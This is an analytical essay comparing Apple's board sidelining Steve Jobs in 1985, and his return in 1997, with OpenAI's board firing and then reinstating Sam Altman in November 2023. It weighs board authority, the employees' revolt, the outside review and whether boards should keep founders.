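# Steve Jobs's 1985 removal at Apple and OpenAI's 2023 firing of Sam Altman: a comparison

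## How Steve Jobs lost his role at Apple in 1985 and regained it in 1997

In 1985, the board of Apple Computer removed co-founder Steve Jobs from any role in running the company. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Altman. Jobs returned after almost twelve years and Altman within five days, and commentators have often used the first case to judge the second.

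A company's board of directors has the legal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day and directs the other managers. The chair leads the board and need not have any power over daily operations, although the same person may also hold a management job. Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, so anyone who controls more than half of the votes can choose the board and, through it, the chief executive. A founder with a smaller stake needs support from other shareholders to do this.

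In early 1985 Jobs was both chair of Apple's board and manager of the division that made the Macintosh computer. As division manager he reported to the chief executive, John Sculley, who answered to the board that Jobs chaired. Jobs was also the largest shareholder, with 11.3% of the stock, according to Bro Uttal's *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (1985), a Fortune cover story that drew on anonymous accounts from several participants. Many years later, Sculley said that Jobs was "above me and below me" in an interview reprinted in Mac History's *Showdown at Apple*.

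### The conflict of 1985

Sculley had been president of PepsiCo's subsidiary Pepsi-Cola USA before he joined Apple in 1983. He knew marketing but nothing about computers. Sculley recalled that Jobs had wanted to be chief executive himself, but the directors would not give the post to a man of 25 or 26. Jobs then courted Sculley for months. Sculley told the computer historian David Greelish in *John Sculley* (2011) that his task was to keep the ageing Apple II selling for at least three more years so that its profits could pay for the Macintosh.

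The Apple II brought in nearly $1 billion in 1984, about twice the revenue of the Macintosh, which Apple had launched that January. The Macintosh division had planned to sell 150,000 machines over the Christmas season but, by Uttal's figures, fell about 50,000 short. Sales averaged 19,000 a month in the first quarter of 1985 and kept falling. Apple's profit dropped from $46 million in the Christmas quarter to $10 million in the next. The Lisa, an office computer that went on sale in 1983, did worse. By early 1985 it was getting a few hundred orders a month, according to Low End Mac, a website on Apple's history. Apple withdrew it that year, according to MPR News' *A chronology of Steve Jobs at Apple* (2011).

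Jobs wanted to respond to the slump by cutting the price of the Macintosh, continuing to advertise it heavily and playing down the Apple II. Sculley told Greelish that he had refused because a public company could not afford both the lower price and the advertising. Sculley took the dispute to the board, which asked Mike Markkula, a director and former Apple president, to interview the company's executives. After about ten days, Markkula reported that Sculley was right.

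Uttal's informants gave the directors more of the initiative. They said the board had pressed Sculley since December 1984 to assert his authority, and that he had put it off, partly out of concern for Jobs's feelings. They also described a quarrel about competence as much as strategy: Sculley complained that Jobs's division was months late with important products, including a large disk drive that business customers needed, and Jobs told friends that Sculley did not understand how products were developed. Both versions can be true, but Uttal's sources are probably the better guide to who pushed first, because they spoke within weeks of the events and Sculley spoke 26 years later.

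The board met on 10 and 11 April 1985. Sculley told the directors they could either back him in asking Jobs to step down from the Macintosh division or look for a new chief executive. Andy Hertzfeld, one of the Macintosh's designers, remembered that the directors had hoped to talk Jobs into a role as a product visionary, but that Jobs instead lobbied them to remove Sculley. The directors sided with Sculley, so Jobs would give up the division but stay on as chair.

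However, they set no date. Sculley took the decision as the start of a gradual handover, but Jobs saw it as "a reprieve", according to one of Uttal's sources. This may be why Low End Mac reports that the board left Jobs in charge of the division after the April meeting.

The handover soon went wrong. Jobs and Sculley had both been courting Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, to run the division next, and Gassée asked for a written guarantee of the date he would take over. This outraged Jobs, who thought Gassée should prove himself first. Jobs began telling friends that Apple was too small for both him and Sculley. On Thursday 23 May he told his closest aides that Sculley wanted him out, and they proposed phoning the directors one by one to win them over.

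Sculley found out almost at once because Jobs had confided in Gassée, who told Apple's chief counsel, according to Low End Mac. The next morning Sculley confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee, which spent three hours looking for a future role for him and found none. That afternoon Jobs told his staff, in tears, that he was resigning, but they talked him out of it. Over the holiday weekend he asked Sculley for any operating job. On Monday he invited Markkula to dinner with his managers, hoping to sway the board. Markkula, who owned 9% of the stock, said little. Sculley then called the directors, and all of them supported him, according to Low End Mac.

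Jobs was Apple's largest shareholder, but his 11.3% stake was never enough to elect a board. He could remove Sculley only by persuading the directors, and they had already sided with Sculley.

On Tuesday 28 May Sculley told Jobs by telephone that he would have no operating role in the new organisation. The company announced the reorganisation three days later. Apple replaced its product divisions with departments for functions such as engineering, manufacturing and marketing, so there was no longer a Macintosh division to run. Within weeks it cut 1,200 jobs and warned of its first quarterly loss.

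Jobs remained chairman over the summer but had little to do. He promoted the Macintosh at French universities and travelled to the Soviet Union to look for sales. He also began to sell his Apple stock. The Los Angeles Times' *Apple's Steven Jobs is selling 850,000 shares* (1985) reported in August that he still had about 6 million of Apple's 62 million shares, just under a tenth.

On 12 September Jobs told the board that he was thinking of starting a new venture connected with education. He said he would take some Apple employees with him, but not enough to disrupt the company. After the directors had talked in private, Sculley said he would like Jobs to remain on the board and that Apple might buy 10% of the new firm, as Newsweek reported in *Showdown in Silicon Valley*. The goodwill ended the next day, when Jobs gave Sculley the names of the five employees who were leaving with him. They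 included Susan Barnes, the Macintosh division's controller, and Dan'l Lewin, who ran Apple's sales programme for universities. The new company became NeXT.

Sculley and Jobs gave conflicting accounts of those few days. Sculley told Greelish that Jobs had promised the directors he would not take key people, and that the outside directors were furious when he took them. Jobs wrote in his resignation letter that he had offered to step down as chair on the Thursday, that the board had asked him to wait a week, and that the company had then turned hostile. He added that the reorganisation had left him with "no work to do and no access even to regular management reports".

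Later sources disagree on the date of that letter. Low End Mac gives 13 September, and Poynter (2014) dates the resignation to the 16th. John Eckhouse's *It's Final* (1985), published in the San Francisco Chronicle that same week, reported that Apple received the letter late on Tuesday 17 September, which fits the letter's mention of "last Thursday's board meeting". Apple refused to accept it because Jobs had resigned as chair without saying that he was also resigning as a director, and the company wanted both in writing. Apple asked for a second letter and accepted his departure on 19 September.

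The distinction mattered because a director owes the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for its benefit. Grover Wickersham, a securities lawyer whom Eckhouse interviewed, guessed that Apple, which later sued, wanted a clear record that Jobs had been a director while arranging to start another firm.

### Was Jobs fired?

Sculley's word for what happened to Jobs in 1985 is "demoted", which is more accurate than "fired", although Jobs hardly left Apple by choice. He was not the chief executive, so the board could not dismiss him from that post the way OpenAI's board later dismissed Altman. It took the Macintosh division from him, and Sculley's reorganisation gave him nothing in exchange. He stayed on as chair for three and a half months without operating power, then resigned.

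Popular retellings often blur the distinction between Jobs's role in running Apple and his position as chair. A 2010 Daily Beast article refers to "firing" Jobs but also mentions his "ceremonial chairmanship". Cain's *Behind the Boardroom Coup That Forced Steve Jobs Into Exile*, a note on a 2026 book, says Apple pushed Jobs out as chair in April 1985. That cannot be right, because in July Sculley told reporters that there was no role for Jobs in running the company, "either today or in the future", but that he still had one as chair of the board. Technologizer's *Steve Jobs Steps Down the First Time* (2011) reproduces the newspaper report.

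After his resignation, Jobs told Newsweek that Sculley had publicly declared there was no role for him at Apple, then or in the future, but he left out the part of the statement about the chair. The omission is understandable, since the chair was by then an empty title. In the same interview, he said that he respected Sculley's right to make the decision. He was harsher ten years later in the television documentary *Triumph of the Nerds*, where he said "I hired the wrong guy" and accused Sculley of destroying everything Jobs had worked for.

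Sculley came to regret how the board had arranged their jobs. "Maybe he should have been the CEO and I should have been the president," he told The Daily Beast in 2010. He thought the two might never have fallen out if someone had settled their roles in advance, as he would expect "a really good board" to do. Elsewhere he called his own hiring as chief executive a mistake, because Jobs had always wanted the post and it would have been more honest to find a way to give it to him. He also blamed himself for not trying to bring Jobs back in 1993, when his own time at Apple was ending.

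Despite his regret, Sculley still maintained in 2011 that he had been right about the business, that the Macintosh of 1985 was too weak for what Jobs wanted from it, and that Apple had "no choice" but to rely on the Apple II. By then, Jobs's second period at Apple had made it the most valuable technology company in the world, which must have influenced Sculley's view of what the directors should have seen in a 30-year-old division manager who was missing his targets.

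### The return

Apple's sales fell from $11.1 billion in fiscal 1995 to $7.1 billion in fiscal 1997, when it lost $1 billion, as Liu (1997) reported for CNN. Gilbert Amelio, a director since 1994, became chief executive in February 1996. One of his worst problems was that Apple could not finish a new operating system for the Macintosh, so he considered buying one.

The leading candidate was Be, a start-up run by Gassée. In November 1996 Jobs telephoned Apple's chief technologist, Ellen Hancock, to warn her against Be. Early in December he went to see Amelio and offered NeXT instead, as Brent Schlender recounts in *Something's Rotten in Cupertino* (1997). NeXT had failed as a computer maker and survived by selling software, but it had made a profit in only one year. Apple and NeXT agreed terms on 20 December.

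Published figures for the price run from about $400 million to $429 million. The lower one is the approximate sum that Apple (1997) gave in its press release, and it matches the terms that Schlender reported: $377.5 million in cash, plus 1.5 million Apple shares worth about $22.5 million. The final accounting is in Apple's *Form 10-Q* (1997), the quarterly report that it filed with the US securities regulator. There the total is $425 million, made up as follows:

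| Component | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash to NeXT's shareholders | 319 |
| 1.5 million Apple shares | 25 |
| Apple stock options for holders of NeXT options | 16 |
| Cash to NeXT's lenders | 56 |
| Closing and related costs | 9 |

With the net liabilities that Apple took over, the figure comes to $427 million.

Jobs received about $100 million of the cash and all 1.5 million shares. He came back as an adviser to Amelio, with no operating job. Schlender heard that Jobs had also offered to join the board and that Amelio had put him off. But in February 1997 Amelio cut back Hancock's responsibilities and put two men who had worked for Jobs at NeXT in charge of engineering, Avie Tevanian for software and Jon Rubinstein for hardware.

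Jobs did not keep the Apple shares he received in the NeXT deal. Apple's *Form S-3* (1997) registered the 1.5 million shares for resale in May 1997, when they were worth about $25 million. By 7 November, he owned only one share, according to Apple's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report. He had also sold all but one of his shares after leaving Apple in 1985.

According to Apple, Amelio resigned as an officer effective 8 July and received a severance payment of $6.7 million. But the journalist Adam Lashinsky (2012), in *When Steve Jobs Returned to Apple*, says that Apple fired him. In March, Schlender had judged that Apple's passive board was unlikely to take a step as drastic as replacing Amelio with Jobs. Four months later, Jobs was leading the company in practice, though not yet in title.

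His first clash with the directors was over stock options. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth using only when the market price is higher. Apple had granted its executives options at $17 in February 1997 and at $18.375 in April, but by July the shares had dropped to about $13. Jobs wanted to lower the options' fixed price to give staff a reason to stay. The board resisted, and Jobs urged the directors to resign if they felt so strongly about it, according to Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*.

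The directors gave way on the options first. They let employees exchange their old options for new ones priced at $13.25 if they accepted a new three-year waiting period. That price comes from Apple's filings, which are more reliable than Cult of Mac's figure of $13.81. Employees exchanged nearly 7.9 million options as of 11 July.

On 5 August 1997 every member of the board resigned except Edgar Woolard and Gareth Chang, who had both joined the year before. Those who resigned included Markkula, who had backed Sculley in 1985. Four new directors replaced them: Jobs; Larry Ellison, the chief executive of the software company Oracle and Jobs's closest friend; Jerome York, a former finance chief of Chrysler and IBM; and William Campbell, who had run Apple's sales under Sculley and had told a reporter in September 1985 that the company was doing "just fine" without Jobs.

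Jobs had replaced most of the board, though he had no legal right to do so. Shareholders elect directors, and in July Jobs was not a director and held at most 1.2% of the shares, far less than the 11.3% he held when he lost his role twelve years earlier. The old directors could have refused to go. His power as a founder in 1997 came instead from the belief that nobody else could do the job. Ellison had told Schlender in March, "Steve's the only one who can save Apple."

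Apple's shareholders voted on directors afterwards. The company elected its directors in two groups for two-year terms, so Jobs, Ellison and Woolard would stand for election at the next annual meeting, while Campbell, York and Chang still had time left in their terms. Apple knew of nobody who owned more than 5% of its stock, so no outside shareholder could challenge the new arrangement alone.

On 6 August, a day after the change of board, Apple announced that its rival Microsoft would invest $150 million. The preferred shares Microsoft was to receive carried no votes, so it would have no say in choosing Apple's directors, and it could not normally sell them for three years. Lashinsky describes Apple at this point as 90 days from insolvency. That is hard to believe, because Apple's balance sheet showed $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its loss for the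 quarter was $56 million. Microsoft's money added about an eighth to that reserve. Lashinsky also mentions Microsoft's promise to keep making Office for the Macintosh, which was probably worth more than the money because many customers would not have bought the machine without Office.

The board did not make Jobs interim chief executive until its first regular meeting in September 1997, although some accounts give him the title from July. Four of the board's six directors, including Jobs, had joined in August. Apple announced the appointment on September 16 in a press release attached to its *Form 8-K* (1997). The directors expected to find a permanent chief executive before the end of the year, but Jobs kept the word "interim" in his title until 2000.

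## Board authority: why OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman lasted five days

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Like Apple's directors in 1985, they had formal authority, the legal right to make such a decision, but they turned out to lack effective authority, the ability to make it last once staff, investors and partners had reacted.

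### The directors and their powers

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Early that year the board had nine members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders included Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other three outsiders, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, resigned during 2023.

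Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The resignations shrank the board from nine directors to six, which reduced the majority needed from five to four, the number of directors left besides Altman and Brockman.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He testified under oath in October 2025 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor and who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

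### 17 to 22 November 2023

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel on the Friday, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when he joined a video call. Sutskever told him he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, for which she conducted more than 300 interviews. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (2026), retells it.

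The directors wrote in a statement that day that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job and report to her. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reported that he quit the same afternoon. Three researchers followed him. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, 2023), had received little notice of the firing.

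An internal memo to staff then ruled out malfeasance as the cause but gave no other explanation. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. By Saturday, the directors had reportedly agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but they let a deadline pass.

The directors also looked for new leadership. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were more receptive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

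On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire both men. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, after two other outsiders had reportedly turned them down. Microsoft responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to set up a new AI research team.

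On Monday OpenAI's employees issued a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and about 745 of the 770 employees signed it. According to Hao, Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in the firing. He later testified that he had changed sides to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Keach Hagey, a journalist and biographer of Altman, wrote that Sutskever had expected the employees to cheer. Sutskever corrected this under oath, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

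The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman's reinstatement was public by the next day. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had fired Altman to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside review of the affair. A week later, Altman and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

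The directors kept their legal authority throughout, since the letter had no legal force and the investors had no vote. Altman could not return without the directors' agreement, which is probably why they could still keep him off the board and insist on a review. By Monday, though, they faced losing almost all of the company's staff if they did not make a deal.

### The outside review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

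These two findings are compatible. A board may dismiss a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in them, but very little conduct would oblige it to do so. The second finding is therefore weaker than it may sound, and the summary leaves open whether a reasonable board might have fired Altman on the same evidence.

The lawyers were more critical of the procedure, finding that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable without notifying important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the directors' original claim of a "deliberative review process", although WilmerHale also concluded that their public statement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's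 *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

OpenAI released no full report, and it is unclear whether a written one exists. OODA Loop wrote that WilmerHale's lawyers had submitted a report, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only that the firm briefed the committee several times. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman recalled that directors who joined later had heard the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this.

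Outsiders don't have the evidence, so they have to rely on the committee's judgement. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But both men had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a harsh verdict would have called that deal into question. Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors, on the day the summary came out.

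### Why the directors fired Altman

WilmerHale traced the decision to fire Altman to a loss of trust, and the directors' later accounts mostly agree. The firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Early press reports had linked the firing to a supposed research breakthrough or to a dispute about safety.

Toner testified for the Musk trial in May 2026 that "a phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,'" referring to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had given examples in 2024, saying that Altman did not tell the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, did not disclose that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Safety was therefore part of the dispute as one of the subjects on which the directors thought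 they could not rely on what Altman told them.

Zilis supported the point about ChatGPT, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about its release without any communication with the directors, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner had given much the same account two years earlier.

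The main document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described a year of collecting evidence. The deposition transcript supports the narrower claim that he had thought about removing Altman for a year and put the memo together after the directors asked him for screenshots.

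Most or all of those screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check what she told him. He wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He named several people the directors might want to talk to, but knew of no discussion about contacting them. Asked about this in 2025, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

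Murati later gave some of that first-hand evidence. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reported her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. She testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Sutskever seems to have described the same episode in his memo. Murati also testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another.

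The New Yorker's 2026 investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, another former OpenAI executive, who left and co-founded Anthropic, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever, Amodei and Murati all now run competitors of OpenAI, though Sutskever wrote his memo while he still worked there.

Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, telling the court in May 2026 that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He can also point out that the directors never put their case to him before firing him, and that a later board expressed full confidence in him after hearing WilmerHale's findings.

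The trial did not settle whether the directors had good cause to fire Altman. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jury found Musk had sued too late, which ended the case before jurors could weigh its merits. Even a full verdict might not have answered the question, because the merits concerned Musk's donations and the promises made to him. The memo's existence, the vote and the wording of the board's statement are well documented. Murati's account of the safety board is sworn and first-hand, but disputed. The claim about Y Combinator reached the directors third-hand, and they should not have relied on it without checking.

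### Twelve years and five days

The two boards faced very different conditions:

| Factor | Apple, 1985 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive ready to lead | Sculley, already chief executive | Murati, who wanted Altman back, then Shear, an outsider |
| Company's health | Profit and Macintosh sales falling | Valued at about $80 billion, with $1 billion in revenue expected |
| Explanation offered | A dispute over strategy and missed targets that managers knew about | One phrase, with no examples |
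| Notice to partners | No partner with comparable influence | Little notice to Microsoft |
| Staff's financial stake | Shares that already traded on the stock market | A pending share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion |
| Somewhere to go together | None in May; five employees left with Jobs in September | Microsoft, which was ready to take everyone |

Jobs's twelve years away from Apple make its board look stronger than it was. His absence lasted until Apple needed an operating system and a new leader, and by 1997 most of the directors from 1985 had left. It is fairer to compare the first weeks after each decision, when Apple's directors faced no revolt on the scale of OpenAI's.

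Apple's directors had an easier task because their chief executive stayed in place. OpenAI's directors removed theirs and had no willing successor. Murati began working for Altman's return almost as soon as she replaced him, and the directors spent the weekend offering the job to outsiders. Toner later said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind (凤凰网科技, 2026, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*).

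Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff probably did the most to make the board give way. Quitting a well-paid job alone is risky, but hundreds of people who move together to a rich employer risk much less. The timing fits this explanation, because on Sunday the directors could still turn Altman down and appoint Shear. Microsoft then announced its offer, nearly all the staff threatened to accept it, and the directors gave way within two days. But the offer can't be the only cause, because the directors had reportedly been close to giving way on Saturday, before Microsoft made it. Apple's employees had no such offer in 1985, when their company was about to lay people off.

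Money mattered too, though it is hard to say how much, because the signatures on the employees' letter don't show why people signed. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer in which employees could sell their shares at a set price. The firing put that sale at risk, and it went ahead after Altman returned. An employee might have signed to protect the sale, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the company seemed to be collapsing. Toner has said that many also feared retaliation if they did not support him.

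Murati's position is the main reason to doubt that a fuller explanation would have saved the decision. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but still wanted him as chief executive because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". However, she also pressed the directors for a better justification, and they might have kept some of the staff and investors if they had given one. Most employees had never seen the memo and knew only the phrase about candour.

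The lack of a successor and employees' chance to leave together seem to explain the most, with the tender offer and the board's thin explanation adding to the pressure. All six factors differed between the two companies, and all favoured Apple's board, so comparing the two cases cannot separate their effects or establish this ranking. The order of events at OpenAI is better evidence because it shows which pressures arrived before the directors gave way. A more useful test would be a case where a board dismissed the founder of a thriving company with a willing successor already in place.

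### Was it a coup?

OpenAI's bylaws gave its directors the power to fire Altman, so the firing was not literally a coup, which is a seizure of power by people with no right to it. The venture investor Ron Conway called it a "Board coup" that day and compared it with Apple's treatment of Jobs in 1985. At a staff meeting the same day, Sutskever denied that the firing was a hostile takeover.

The word can still express a complaint about how the directors fired Altman, and parts of that complaint are fair. They worked in secret. Sutskever used disappearing email and left Altman and Brockman, who were also directors, out of the discussions because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". That was a reason for keeping quiet while the directors gathered evidence, but a poor reason for denying Altman a hearing once they had four votes.

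The board also acted in haste, and Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The board stated a cause but gave outsiders no way to judge it, so the complaint that it stated none is only partly right.

None of this fits Apple in 1985, so Conway's precedent is a poor one. Jobs could lobby the directors himself, and they had Markkula's findings before they decided. Conway's word better fits the two returns, if it fits either case at all. Jobs in 1997 and OpenAI's employees in 2023 had no legal power to remove directors, but both pressed them to resign, and each time most of the board left. Jobs joined his new board at once, whereas Altman had to wait until March 2024.

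## Founder power: does the Jobs story show that boards should keep founders?

Soon after Altman returned to OpenAI, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt criticised the directors who had fired him. "Don't fire a Steve Jobs," he told a conference run by the news site Axios. "I mean, c'mon guys, you work it out." Fox Business' *Former Google CEO likens OpenAI's Sam Altman to Apple's Steve Jobs* also reported that Schmidt cited Altman's hard work in building the AI industry and the loyalty of his staff, who revolted when he lost his job.

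Schmidt did not set out an argument, but his advice depends on something like these claims:

1. Apple pushed out an exceptional founder in 1985.
2. Apple declined because he had gone.
3. His return saved the company.
4. Altman resembles Jobs in the ways that matter.

If all four are true, OpenAI's board probably repeated Apple's mistake.

The Bloomberg writer Ashlee Vance thought OpenAI's mistake was worse than Apple's. He likened it to Apple firing Jobs after the iPhone had become a bestseller, according to Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*. The venture capitalist Matt Turck joked that Altman's return was like Jobs's "but for the TikTok generation", according to the Hermiston Herald's *Comparing the sudden firings of Sam Altman and Steve Jobs* (2023).

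Sculley himself compared Jobs and Altman in 2025, saying that both "think beyond technology" and care about how people experience it, according to GMX's *Apple seeing its 'first real competitor' in decades with OpenAI*. That supports the resemblance, but he was discussing OpenAI as a competitor to Apple, not whether OpenAI's board was right to fire Altman.

### How Jobs looked in 1985

In 1985, before the iPod and the iPhone made Jobs look exceptional, Apple's directors saw a young manager who was missing his targets. Press coverage of his departure, collected in 2023 by the podcast and newsletter publisher CAFE, shows that outsiders disagreed about him.

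Edwin Yoder, a Washington Post columnist, complained that modern companies "lose touch with their sometimes cranky creators", whereas Henry Ford had managed to stay at his company. Robert Samuelson, another Post columnist, called Jobs a "fallen folk hero" who had tried to prove that people could succeed in business without giving up their individuality. But Samuelson did not think the public's fascination with Jobs had much to do with his remaining importance to the computer industry. John Dvorak of InfoWorld magazine hoped to have heard the last of Jobs as "guru, seer, visionary" and compared him to the pet rock, a forgotten fad.

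The best evidence for Schmidt's side comes from Michael Moritz, who had written a history of Apple. He said in 1985 that Jobs seemed able to see "slightly beyond the horizon". So at least one well-informed observer recognised the talent that later made Jobs famous. But the directors had to decide whether Jobs should run the Macintosh division, and its results counted against him.

### Did Apple decline because Jobs left?

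The dates do not fit this claim well. Uttal's figures imply that the Apple II and the Macintosh together brought in about $1.5 billion in 1984. Apple's collapse came after its sales had reached $11.1 billion in fiscal 1995, ten years after Jobs left and two years after Sculley did.

Sales can hide a decline, though, because the whole personal computer market was growing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs* describes Apple as losing much of its market share in the decade after Jobs left. Apple's failure to finish a new operating system must also have developed over years, and a founder who cared so much about products might have dealt with it sooner.

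NeXT's poor record in the years after Jobs left Apple gives little support to the idea that Apple would have done better if it had kept him. Jobs would have had far more money and customers at Apple, so NeXT is an imperfect guide to how he would have done there. But it is at least as easy to blame Apple's decline on the decisions of Sculley and his two successors as on Jobs's absence.

### Did Jobs have to leave in order to succeed?

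The claim that Jobs's return saved Apple has the most support. Apple was losing a lot of money when he came back. It launched the successful iMac in 1998 and later thrived. Its cash reserve and Microsoft's help gave him time, but he probably deserves most of the credit.

Apple's success after Jobs returned is poor evidence that the directors should have kept him in 1985. Buying NeXT brought Apple an operating system and two engineering chiefs as well as Jobs. If he had stayed at Apple, he would not have founded NeXT.

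Jobs took a similar view. In his 2005 commencement speech at Stanford, he said that being fired from Apple was the best thing that could have happened to him because it let him be a beginner again. He also said that NeXT's technology was central to Apple's revival. His remark about being a beginner is weak evidence, because graduation speakers tend to look for the good in setbacks and he might have learned the same lessons at Apple. The point about NeXT's technology is stronger because it doesn't depend on how he felt about those years.

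Concluding that founders benefit from being forced out would be just as wrong. Jobs's history is consistent with the board having been right, wrong, or wrong but lucky.

### Does Altman resemble Jobs?

Both men were famous co-founders who lost a dispute with their boards while still young. Lichtenberg and Ivanova pointed out that Altman, unusually for a founder, held no shares in his company, and that he was known for raising money and betting on ambitious technology. They also wrote that Jobs was Apple's "co-CEO" in 1985. He never held that post, and the error makes the two cases look more alike than they were.

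The bigger difference is between the two boards' complaints. Apple's directors were dissatisfied with how Jobs ran his division, so evidence of exceptional talent would have been a relevant reply. OpenAI's directors said they could not rely on what Altman told them, and evidence of talent would not address that complaint, whether or not it was justified.

Vance was right that firing a chief executive at the height of a company's success puts more at risk. The board also can't point to bad results to justify the firing. But OpenAI's directors didn't claim bad results, and directors need accurate information even more when their company becomes powerful.

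Schmidt based his argument on the employees' revolt. "How much more feedback do you need in your 360 about the CEO?" he asked, referring to a performance review in which colleagues give their opinions. Altman and Jobs differ most in how many employees backed them, since only five left Apple with Jobs. The revolt was good evidence that firing Altman would harm OpenAI, but weaker evidence that he deserved to keep his job, because most employees could not know what he had told the directors.

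David Streitfeld, a New York Times journalist, was more sceptical of the comparison. In an essay that the Deccan Herald published while Altman was still out of his job, he called the visionary founder one of Silicon Valley's most persistent clichés and listed people who had fallen short of it:

- Elizabeth Holmes modelled herself on Jobs and pretended that her company Theranos had a working blood test.
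- Adam Neumann promised to reinvent the office with WeWork, which had just declared bankruptcy.
- Sam Bankman-Fried, once the bright promise of cryptocurrency, was awaiting sentencing for fraud.
- Kyle Vogt had resigned that weekend from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business, after one of its cars ran over a woman whom another driver had hit.
- Elon Musk had damaged his reputation and his finances by buying Twitter.

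These are very different kinds of failure, and Musk kept control of his companies. But Holmes and Bankman-Fried are a problem for Schmidt's rule. A board that wants to avoid firing a Steve Jobs needs a way to tell him from an Elizabeth Holmes before the outcome is known, and loyal staff and a high valuation don't distinguish the two. Streitfeld selected failures just as Schmidt selected a success, so neither's examples can show how often boards are right to remove a founder.

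### Research on replacing founders

Almost half of founding chief executives leave the job within four years, and three-quarters of those who leave are fired, according to *Do You Want To Be Rich* (2016), which introduces a video by Noam Wasserman of Harvard Business School.

The effect of replacing a founder is hard to measure because investors often do it when a company is already in trouble. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) studied 11,929 start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008 and backed by venture capital. About 15% had replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, those firms were less likely than the others to go public or be sold.

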